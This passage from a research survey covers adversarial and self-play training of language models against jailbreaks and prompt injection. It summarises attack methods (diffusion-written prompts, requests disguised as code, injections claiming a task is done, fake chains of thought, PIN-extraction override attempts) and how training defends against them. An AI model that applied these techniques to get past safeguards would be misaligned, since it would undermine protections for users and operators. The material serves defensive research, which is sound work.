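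On Mistral-7B, reweighting worked best with a divergence limit of about 0.1. Larger limits made attacks more successful, probably because training then relied on too few examples. Recalculating T for every batch gave the 20.6% average attack success rate, compared with 36.9% for learning it gradually and 53.6% for keeping it fixed, which was worse than CAPO without any reweighting.

WARDEN can only shift weight among the requests and attacks that training produces. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

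### Prompts outside the training data

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed an early sign of this problem while chatting with their models. Requests in the training data are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but complied when the request began with "Could you please explain". The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained had a similar weakness.

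In their 2026 study of the distribution gap, Hu and colleagues tested this kind of weakness with an attack that works backward from a harmful answer to a prompt. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker gives the diffusion model the beginning of a harmful answer and leaves the prompt blank, and the model fills in prompts that could plausibly have led to that answer. Prompts written this way for one model also worked on others far more often than GCG suffixes did.

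The researchers tested Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. They allowed 1,024 diffusion-written prompts per request, 20 rounds of PAIR, 1,000 versions with scrambled letters and capitals, and 1,000 sampled answers to the plain request. A single success was enough to count the request as broken. The table gives the percentage broken by each attack, and the last column the percentage broken by at least one:

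| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |

CAT cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4% and stopped the scrambled text completely, but it cut the success rate of diffusion prompts only from 98% to 88%. Robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to real text, but mostly to text that resembles the training requests.

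The 77% for MixAT is far higher than the 15% that Dékany's team measured for the same training method. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the later test used different requests, another judge and a new attack, but the new attack explains most of the gap. The other four attacks broke 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of requests, so at most 10% together. The large number of attempts alone doesn't explain the new attack's success, since 1,000 tries with scrambled text broke only 2%. The diffusion prompts themselves must have been much more effective.

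### A weak search or the wrong prompts?

Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error in adversarial training. One is a weak inner search, which misses the worst perturbation of a given prompt. The other is training prompts that don't represent the prompts people could write. A stronger search reduces only the first error, so it may do nothing about the past-tense trick mentioned earlier.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both. They took 100 harmful answers from HarmBench's training set and used a diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each. They kept the 16 prompts per answer that worked best on the model they were about to train, and ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts. They also found that removing the loss cut-offs improved robustness, and did so for both DAT and the CAT model they compared it with.

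A theorem supports the use of prompts from a diffusion model. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over the real distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_diff the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If no loss is larger than M in absolute value, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same harmful answer. Total variation distance is the smallest fraction of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because the loss lies between −M and M, moving a fraction ε changes the average loss by at most 2Mε. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the average losses on real and generated prompts can differ by at most 1.

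The key assumption is that ε is small. If the diffusion model never writes the kinds of prompts that make up 30% of real prompts, ε is at least 0.3, and with M = 5 the bound is at least 3. At ε = 1, the bound adds nothing to the fact that both averages lie between −M and M. Hu and colleagues assume a bound on ε but do not measure ε.

The theorem also differs from the method in two ways. It assumes a perfect inner search, but CAT finds only an approximate worst case. It also covers all the prompts that the diffusion model might write, but DAT keeps only the most effective 16 out of 1,000. In a comparison adjusted so that the models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts stopped the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for training on the 16 least effective.

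More fundamentally, the bound applies to an average over prompts, so it gives little protection against a rare kind of prompt that an attacker seeks out.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In the same test as before, the results on Llama3-8B were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
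| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

CAT did not protect against diffusion prompts, and training on unperturbed diffusion prompts did not protect against scrambled text. With either method alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests. Combining the two reduced this to 36%. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the share fell from 93% with CAT to 18% with DAT. More varied training prompts also helped. With 16 prompts per request instead of one, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%.

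The comparison favours DAT, however, because its training prompts came from the same method as the strongest test attack, which was held out for CAT and MixAT. The other four attacks succeeded about as rarely against DAT (8%, 8%, 0% and 2%) as against MixAT with GCG (4%, 3%, 2% and 1%). The drop to 36% is good evidence that better coverage helps against the prompts it covers, but we can infer little from it about prompts that a diffusion model is unlikely to write.

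Chen and colleagues ran an outside test with an attack that disguises a request as computer code. They trained three models with DAT, ReFAT, latent adversarial training and a related method, and measured the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The four methods lowered the score by 81–92% under GCG and by more than half under attacks that translated the request into other languages, but by only 12–19% under the code attack. With DAT on Llama-3-8B, for example, the score under the code attack fell from 22.3 to 19.0.

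Chen and colleagues suggest that these methods train on too few kinds of harmful answer. Most of them push the model towards a fixed answer, and ReFAT's single shift tends to produce plain compliance. Their own inner step adds many perturbations at an early layer and adjusts them, without a target answer, so that their effects at a deeper layer are both large and different from one another. It does this by maximizing the nuclear norm of the effects, which is 1.41 for two effects of size 1 in the same direction and 2 if the directions are perpendicular. Some of the perturbations they found led the model to answer in code, others in another language or in role-play.

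Training against these perturbations reduced the code attack's score to between 6 and 9 on all three models. Variety seemed to matter more than quantity, since the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as all 512. The method used no examples of the code attack, so the result is promising, although the comparison comes from the method's own developers.

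## Does training on the most successful attacks give the most robust model?

Training on strong attacks can make a model much more robust, but the attacks that succeed most often don't always make the best training data. Some only appear to succeed because the judge made a mistake. Others do succeed but repeat one trick in different words, so training on thousands of them may fix only a few weaknesses. In a comparison from November 2026, training on attacks from the tool that broke twice as many training tasks produced the weaker defence.

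### What more attempts buy

Worst-of-n red-teaming, which keeps the most harmful of n attacks for training, depends on finding attacks that work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as given earlier. At p = 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts.

If training lowers p to 0.1%, 100 attempts have only a 9.5% chance of finding a success, and it takes about 1,000 attempts to bring that chance back to 63%. The trainer therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to find failures to train on as often as before, and so does an attacker.

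The formula holds for one task at a time, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that putting an average p into it generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose p is 10% on a tenth of the tasks and zero on the others. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed on only 10% of the tasks, and further attempts add almost nothing.

The attempts also have to differ. If neither the prompt nor the model's output varies, 100 attempts are no more useful than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to check for this.

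*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which popularized this kind of attack, makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling its letters. The researchers found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and language models couldn't tell successful versions from failed ones. The version a trainer keeps may therefore just have been lucky. If each of 100 versions has a 1% chance of working, the one that worked still has a 1% chance the next time, and training on it should help no more than training on any of the others.

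Some prompts are more dangerous than others, and a small test can miss the worst of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a large set will be by measuring p for each prompt in a small set, including values far too low to show up in a few responses. The logarithm of the highest p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

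For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives about 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a p of about 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast is 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

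Worst-of-n selection can also apply to a model's responses to a single prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) trains a model on the assumption that an attacker will draw N responses and use the worst. With N = 16, the worst response has a 56% chance of being among the most harmful 5% of responses the model would give, so training concentrates on rare failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a sampler trained to produce bad outputs more often, so the model has more of them to learn from.

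### Selection also favours the judge's mistakes

Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags all of these plus 0.5% of the failures. Out of 100,000 attacks, it flags 100 successes and about 500 failures, so 83% of the flagged attacks are failures. If training then cuts the number of successes to 10, that share rises to 98%. A judge that was good enough at the start of training may therefore not be good enough later, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

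Drawing many responses makes this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed responses for successes will report at least one false success on 39.5% of goals after 50 independent tries. The 50% success rate mentioned earlier, which they found for plain requests repeated 100 times, came from a language-model judge. In the same experiment, a check for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and an informal review by hand gave about 42%.

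*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured the accuracy of several judges on 596 responses with human labels. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends on how common harmful responses are. If they made up half of the test set, the classifier must have flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if 1% of attacks succeeded, about 95% of the responses it flagged would be harmless. The real share is probably lower, since many failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to grade. Three general chat models used as judges missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses.

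In worst-of-n training, a judge's accuracy matters most on the responses that are selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, using 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample of these, four other judges did little better than chance at separating real successes from false ones. Adding more judges didn't reliably help, because they were sometimes wrong even when nearly unanimous. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

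Training on false successes wastes computation and may teach a model to refuse prompts that it already handled safely. One precaution is to check each attack before training on it. *WARD* (2026), which trains a filter for web agents, discards attacks that don't match the attacker's goal, look implausible in context or aren't valid injections. Another precaution is to use a different judge for the final test than for training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues used a language-model judge to reward their attacker but tested the attacker on new goals with separate detectors.

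Attacks on agents can be easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent transferred the money or sent the file. Few attacks should then be wrongly counted as successful, but the successful ones may still be poor training data.

### Keeping the best of 240 attacks

The best evidence for training on strong attacks comes from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to resist indirect prompt injection. For each training example, an attacker model revised its injections in response to a judge's scores, and *SecPO* kept the best of 240 candidates. The search always ran against the latest version of the model being trained.

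On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, an adaptive attack with 800 attempts per task succeeded against the resulting model on 8.8% of tasks. The figure for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed attack templates, was 78.8%.

Training on stronger attacks accounts for only part of this improvement. It lowered success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks, and a new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the model close to how the undefended model behaves on text that contains an injection, which is the behaviour that training should remove. The new loss instead keeps the model close to how the undefended model behaves on the same text without the injection.

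### Twice as many break-ins, a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a more successful attack tool produces better training data. They compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, in four stages:

1. Each tool trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, using 560 tasks from a benchmark called AgentDyn. Each task combined a user's legitimate request with an injected one, such as sending money to the attacker. An attack earned a reward of 1 if the agent carried out the injected request and 0 otherwise. The agent itself didn't change during this stage.
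2. The researchers saved every attack that worked at any point in the 250 training steps.
3. They trained the agent on the saved attacks in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy what it had done when there was no injection.
4. They tested the agent on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that they hadn't used in training. ChatInject makes one attempt with a prewritten injection that imitates the model's chat format. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their injections up to 250 and 248 times respectively.

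The last two columns give the highest of the three success rates for each trained agent:

| Agent | Attack tool | Training tasks broken | Attacks saved | Worst result after reinforcement learning | Worst result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
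| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke more training tasks and supplied more attacks for both agents, but training on its attacks gave the worse result in three of the four settings. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, was for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning.

The test has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. The largest gap is 19 broken tasks against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks. If every task were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight tasks about one time in ten. Variation between training runs could make such a gap more likely, since He and colleagues report a single result for each setting.

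The 40 tasks aren't typical either. An adaptive search takes about 250 runs of the agent per task, so the researchers chose only tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random selection of tasks.

These results are good evidence that a higher success rate in red-teaming doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model less robust.

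### Were the attacks all the same?

The proposed explanation is mode collapse, in which an attacker model keeps repeating a few strategies. Rewarding success alone encourages this. Suppose an attacker uses two tricks equally often, and one works 60% of the time and the other 40%. If each round of training scales each trick's share in proportion to its success rate, the better trick's share is 60% after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten. The attacker succeeds more often after each round, but it almost stops using the second trick.

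Both tools have features meant to prevent this, but they reward variation in wording. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable word choices, then reduces it once attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer's diversity rewards measure differences between whole texts. Its developers found that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same strategy.

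To compare strategies instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and searched for 32 basic strategies that could be combined to approximate them all:

minimize over D and Γ: ½ · ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · ‖Γ‖₁

The columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the strategies, and Γ contains the weight of each strategy in each description. The first term is the approximation error. The second is α times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in Γ, and it keeps most entries at zero, so each description uses only a few strategies. One strategy in the resulting dictionary is to claim that the user's task is already finished and then give new instructions. Another is to present the injected request as an item on the agent's to-do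 list.

A second language model then grades how well the dictionary explains a new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. It splits the attack into components and counts the critical ones double. Suppose an attack has two critical components and one minor one. If the dictionary covers only the two critical components, it covers 4/5 of the attack by weight and scores 0.5. If it covers only one critical component, it covers 2/5 and scores 0.

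Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and scored it on ChatInject's injections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving, or fell slightly, after the first two dictionaries. Adding later attacks did little to help the dictionaries explain ChatInject's injections.

The falling scores show a weakness in the measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove a strategy from it. The dictionary has only 32 entries, so common strategies may displace rare ones, and a low score can mean that a strategy is rare in the collection rather than missing. Rarity could still matter for robustness, since a model may learn little from a few examples among thousands.

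The evidence for mode collapse is reasonable, but its link to robustness is less certain. RL-Hammer and PISmith also differ in how they search and how many attacks they try. A more direct test would train agents on equally large collections of attacks that differed only in how varied their strategies were. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause, and that they didn't compare the grading model's scores with human judgments.

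Mode collapse may also depend on whether the target changes. In this comparison, the agent stayed the same while the attackers learned, so a trick that worked kept earning rewards. In SecPO, the search ran against the latest version of the model, so a trick would stop scoring well once the model learned to resist it. This could be one reason selecting the strongest attacks worked well there.

### Rewarding new strategies

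PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the current dictionary can't explain:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A working attack with an explanation score of 0.75 gets a coverage reward of 0.25, and one that the dictionary can't explain at all gets 1. Strange text that fails gets nothing. The attacker also keeps the ordinary reward for success, which is weighted twice as heavily.

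PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding attacks that the old one explained poorly and keeping the earlier entries. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new trick and repeat it indefinitely, and with one that covered only recent attacks, it could return to old tricks once they had dropped out.

This attacker broke 70.5% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.1% on Llama-8B, more than either of the other tools. Its dictionaries also explained ChatInject much better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. Using the same two training methods and the same test as before, its attacks produced the most robust agent in all four settings:

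| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

A red-teaming method can therefore have a high success rate and also produce a robust model. But the coverage reward may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 tasks per step, compared with four for the other tools, so over 250 steps it attempted each task about five times instead of about twice. This alone could have helped it break more tasks and find more strategies. PIPETTE also supplied the largest training set for both agents.

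The complete PIPETTE system changes the defender's training too. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest material contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. An additional reward helps it learn which words in its reasoning and actions lead towards the user's task and which towards the injected one. He and colleagues ran the two adaptive searches against three agents, again with about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks:

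| Agent | TAP, before training | TAP, after | Genetic search, before training | Genetic search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The attacks still succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks, while the agents' performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to its original level. Under the genetic search, attacks against rival trained defences succeeded at rates of 12.5% on Llama-8B and 30.0% on Qwen3.6-27B. The drop is large, but the attacker in this test had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. PIPETTE also collects all its attacks before the agent's training begins, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduces.

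The same team had used a similar dictionary reward a few months earlier, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting agents. That earlier result makes the finding more credible, though it isn't an independent replication.

### Combining known attack skills

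PIPETTE adapted its dictionary from research on jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extracted the techniques, which they call skills, from 32 attack papers published over two years. They found that new jailbreaks were mostly combinations of skills from earlier ones, and that a dictionary with more skills explained new attacks better.

Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, combines these skills into new prompts instead of reusing whole attacks. A dictionary of only 32 skills, for example, gives 496 possible pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Dabas and colleagues report substantially better robustness to unseen jailbreaks, including those spread over several messages, with little over-refusal. They also found that more data wasn't enough and that the training had to cover more skills.

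The two methods get their variety in different ways. PIPETTE's attacker has to discover strategies itself, but every attack it saves has worked against the target agent. Adversarial Déjà Vu starts with techniques that people have already found, so it doesn't depend on an attacker model to explore. But some of its combinations may not work against the model being trained, which would learn less from them.

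Both studies support training on a wide range of strategies, as do the earlier results with diffusion-written prompts and dissimilar perturbations. The claim that new jailbreaks mostly reuse old skills is harder to assess, because a larger dictionary of skills will usually explain more attacks and broadly worded skills could fit almost anything. Even if the pattern held for two years of published attacks, training on combinations of known skills may not protect a model from an attack that depends on a new one.

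## What happens when the attacker learns alongside the model?

Self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time. It usually produces a more robust model than training against a fixed attacker, although other design choices can matter more. The attack success rate tends to rise and fall during this training, and that rate alone can't show whether the defender is improving overall or repeatedly losing and relearning the same defenses.

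The main advantage is that a trick stops earning the attacker a reward once the defender learns to resist it. In the earlier example of mode collapse, one trick worked 60% of the time and another 40%, so the attacker almost stopped using the second. If the defender trains on the first trick until it works only 20% of the time, the attacker switches back to the second. But if the defender forgets how to resist the first trick while learning to resist the second, the attacker can return to the first, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

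### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single language model play both sides. Their method is called Self-RedTeam. Each game has three steps:

1. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious.
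2. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender gains a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the defender's total with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. If both rewards are worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

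| Request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Because some of the requests are harmless, the defender cannot earn the top reward by refusing everything. Both roles receive smaller rewards, separate from the game's, for using the right format, and the attacker also receives them for preserving the request's original intent.

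The model learns both roles at once, unlike in the turn-taking scheme described earlier. A frozen copy of the model plays a batch of games, the trainer updates the model on the results from both sides, and the updated model plays the next batch.

### What would an equilibrium guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that if such a game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The theorem assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and that any safe answer, including a plain refusal, scores at least 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The proof is by contradiction:

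1. Suppose the game is at an equilibrium but some prompt still gets an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker who sent only that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing strategy, so the average must already be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by changing strategy, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

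The guarantee extends to prompts that the attacker never sends, which no test on a list of attacks could establish. But it holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say the theorem doesn't guarantee. The cycling results described earlier give good reason to doubt that training will reach one by itself. "Safe" also means safe according to the classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.

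The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model samples its answers. With sampling, the proof rules out only prompts whose average score is negative. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer worth −1 10% of the time and a good answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time averages 0.35, so the proof doesn't rule it out. An attacker who can repeat the prompt would soon get the unsafe answer.

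The rewards used in training may not fit the theorem either. Suppose the classifier mislabels a disguised request as harmless, and the defender gives a harmful answer. If the two rewards are equal in size, the defender loses 1 point for the harm and gains 1 for not refusing, for a total of 0. Refusing would also have scored 0, so step 3 of the proof fails. The argument holds if the reward for harmlessness is larger.

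### Attacks collapse when only the attacker trains

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same one. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker trained alone repeatedly used themes such as "disinformation campaign", whatever request it started from. It preserved the request's original intent only about 60% of the time, so some of its apparent success came from changing what was requested.

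The natural baseline for a defender trained against a learning attacker is one trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Qwen2.5-14B answered harmfully on three benchmarks of prewritten jailbreaks. The training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations.

| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 16.9 | 13.1 |
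| Fixed attacks | 50.5 | 12.2 | 8.4 |
| Self-play | 37.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

Self-play did better on all three. On a fourth set, of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) role-play jailbreaks, the two methods were about equal, at 10.4% for fixed attacks and 10.6% for self-play. However, self-play changes two things at once, because the defender faces newly written attacks and the model that writes them is also learning. New attacks from an attacker that never improved might have helped nearly as much.

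### Separate models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* tests that possibility. Its method, AdvGame, uses separate models for attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward, which makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender responds badly, it can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the response that would have been right for the opposite kind of request:

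| Request | Defender's goal | Zero-sum attacker's goal | AdvGame attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe, related answer | Any bad response, including gibberish | Compliance |
| Harmless | Helpful compliance | Any bad response, including gibberish | A deflection |

In each round the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge model picks the better answer to each version, then compares those two answers to decide which version was the better attack. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, which resembles the look-ahead methods that reduce cycling. Both models update after every batch.

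The game has a unique equilibrium if every possible prompt and answer has its own adjustable probability, but a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the defender there from being perfectly safe. If the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one with probability p, the equilibrium multiplies the original odds of the safe answer by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. When the judge is 99% sure, the factor is about 10²⁰ and the harmful answer practically disappears. When the judge is only 60% sure, the factor is about 58. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would still give the harmful one 1.7% of the time.

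The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. In the version with a fixed attacker, the attacker learned the required format but not how to jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of prewritten jailbreaks that worked on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
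| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against an attacker that also learned cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 8.5%, compared with 16.6% for training against a fixed attacker and 69.6% before either. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the attacker improving. The other two choices mattered more. Without weight averaging, the training prompts and answers come from the latest models instead of running averages of recent ones. The researchers suggest that this makes each side overfit to the other's latest changes, which fits the earlier finding that averaging can damp oscillation.

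AdvGame also made the model much more resistant to attacks that revise readable prompts. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, while its success rate against a model trained with Self-RedTeam was 37.2%. GCG, whose suffixes are mostly unreadable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, about as often as against the Self-RedTeam model. AdvGame's attacker learns to write natural language, so its defender is trained on few such suffixes. PAIR and GCG were both run with HarmBench's default number of attempts.

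Attacks can become less varied even when the defender is also learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker alone at first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start, and then updates the two in turn. The attacks still became less diverse during joint training, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play on a far larger scale. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. The attacker and the defenders are separate models, and all start as strong reasoning models.

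Take the earlier exercise in which the attacker replaces one search result to make an agent post a secret key. If the agent is searching the web to write a report for a user, one round goes as follows:

1. The program picks the task, its files and one defender from a varied group.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, in this case one search result, and gives the attacker its goal. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original search result.
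3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the final attack into the search result, and the defender carries on from there.
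6. The attacker earns a reward if the agent posts the key. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the report.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't exact opposites. If the agent ignores the injection but never finishes the report, the attacker and the defender have both failed.

### Progress or a cycle?

To study how the two sides develop, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with direct prompt injections, such as attempts to make the defender reveal a secret PIN. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a strategy, then dipped as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker used simple attempts to override the instructions early on and more elaborate attacks later, including fake chains of thought, in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning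 so that the defender treats it as its own.

Progress and cycling can both produce such a curve. Suppose the attacker finds trick A, then B, then C, and the defender learns to resist each in turn. The success rate rises and falls three times whether or not the defender still resists A and B at the end. Other measurements can separate the two cases:

| Measurement | If training is cycling | If the defender is improving |
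|---|---|---|
| Current attacker against current defender | Rises and falls | Can also rise and fall |
| Old attackers against the newest defender | Some succeed again | They keep failing |
| New attackers against old defenders | They beat some and lose to others | They beat nearly all |
| Held-out attacks | Success rises and falls | Success falls fairly steadily |

In the GPT-Red experiments, the defender's robustness to held-out injections rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test and revise its attacks. When the researchers matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, later attackers did better against nearly every defender. If training had gone in cycles, some early attackers should have done better than later ones against defenders that had lost their robustness to the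 early attacks.

This is good evidence of progress, at least in these experiments. A large model can probably learn to resist several tricks at once, for example by ignoring any instruction from an untrusted source. The player in the earlier xy game has only one number to adjust, so every response to the opponent undoes a previous one. Testing with old attackers is still worthwhile, because average robustness can rise even if the model forgets how to resist a particular trick.

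Attackers could still get stuck on a narrow class of attacks. This happened often in preliminary runs with a single defender, and adding defenders with different strengths reduced the problem. Suppose one trick works 90% of the time on defender A and never on defender B, and another does the reverse. An attacker that faces only A has no reason to keep the second trick. If it faces both equally often, using the first trick every time succeeds in 45% of rounds, while probing the defender and then choosing the right trick succeeds in 90%.

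In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that GPT-Red found for one defender often failed on others, which suggests it had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. This is only indirect evidence that the attacks were varied, since attacks that share a strategy could also fail to transfer if they exploit small quirks of each defender.

### Training against saved opponents

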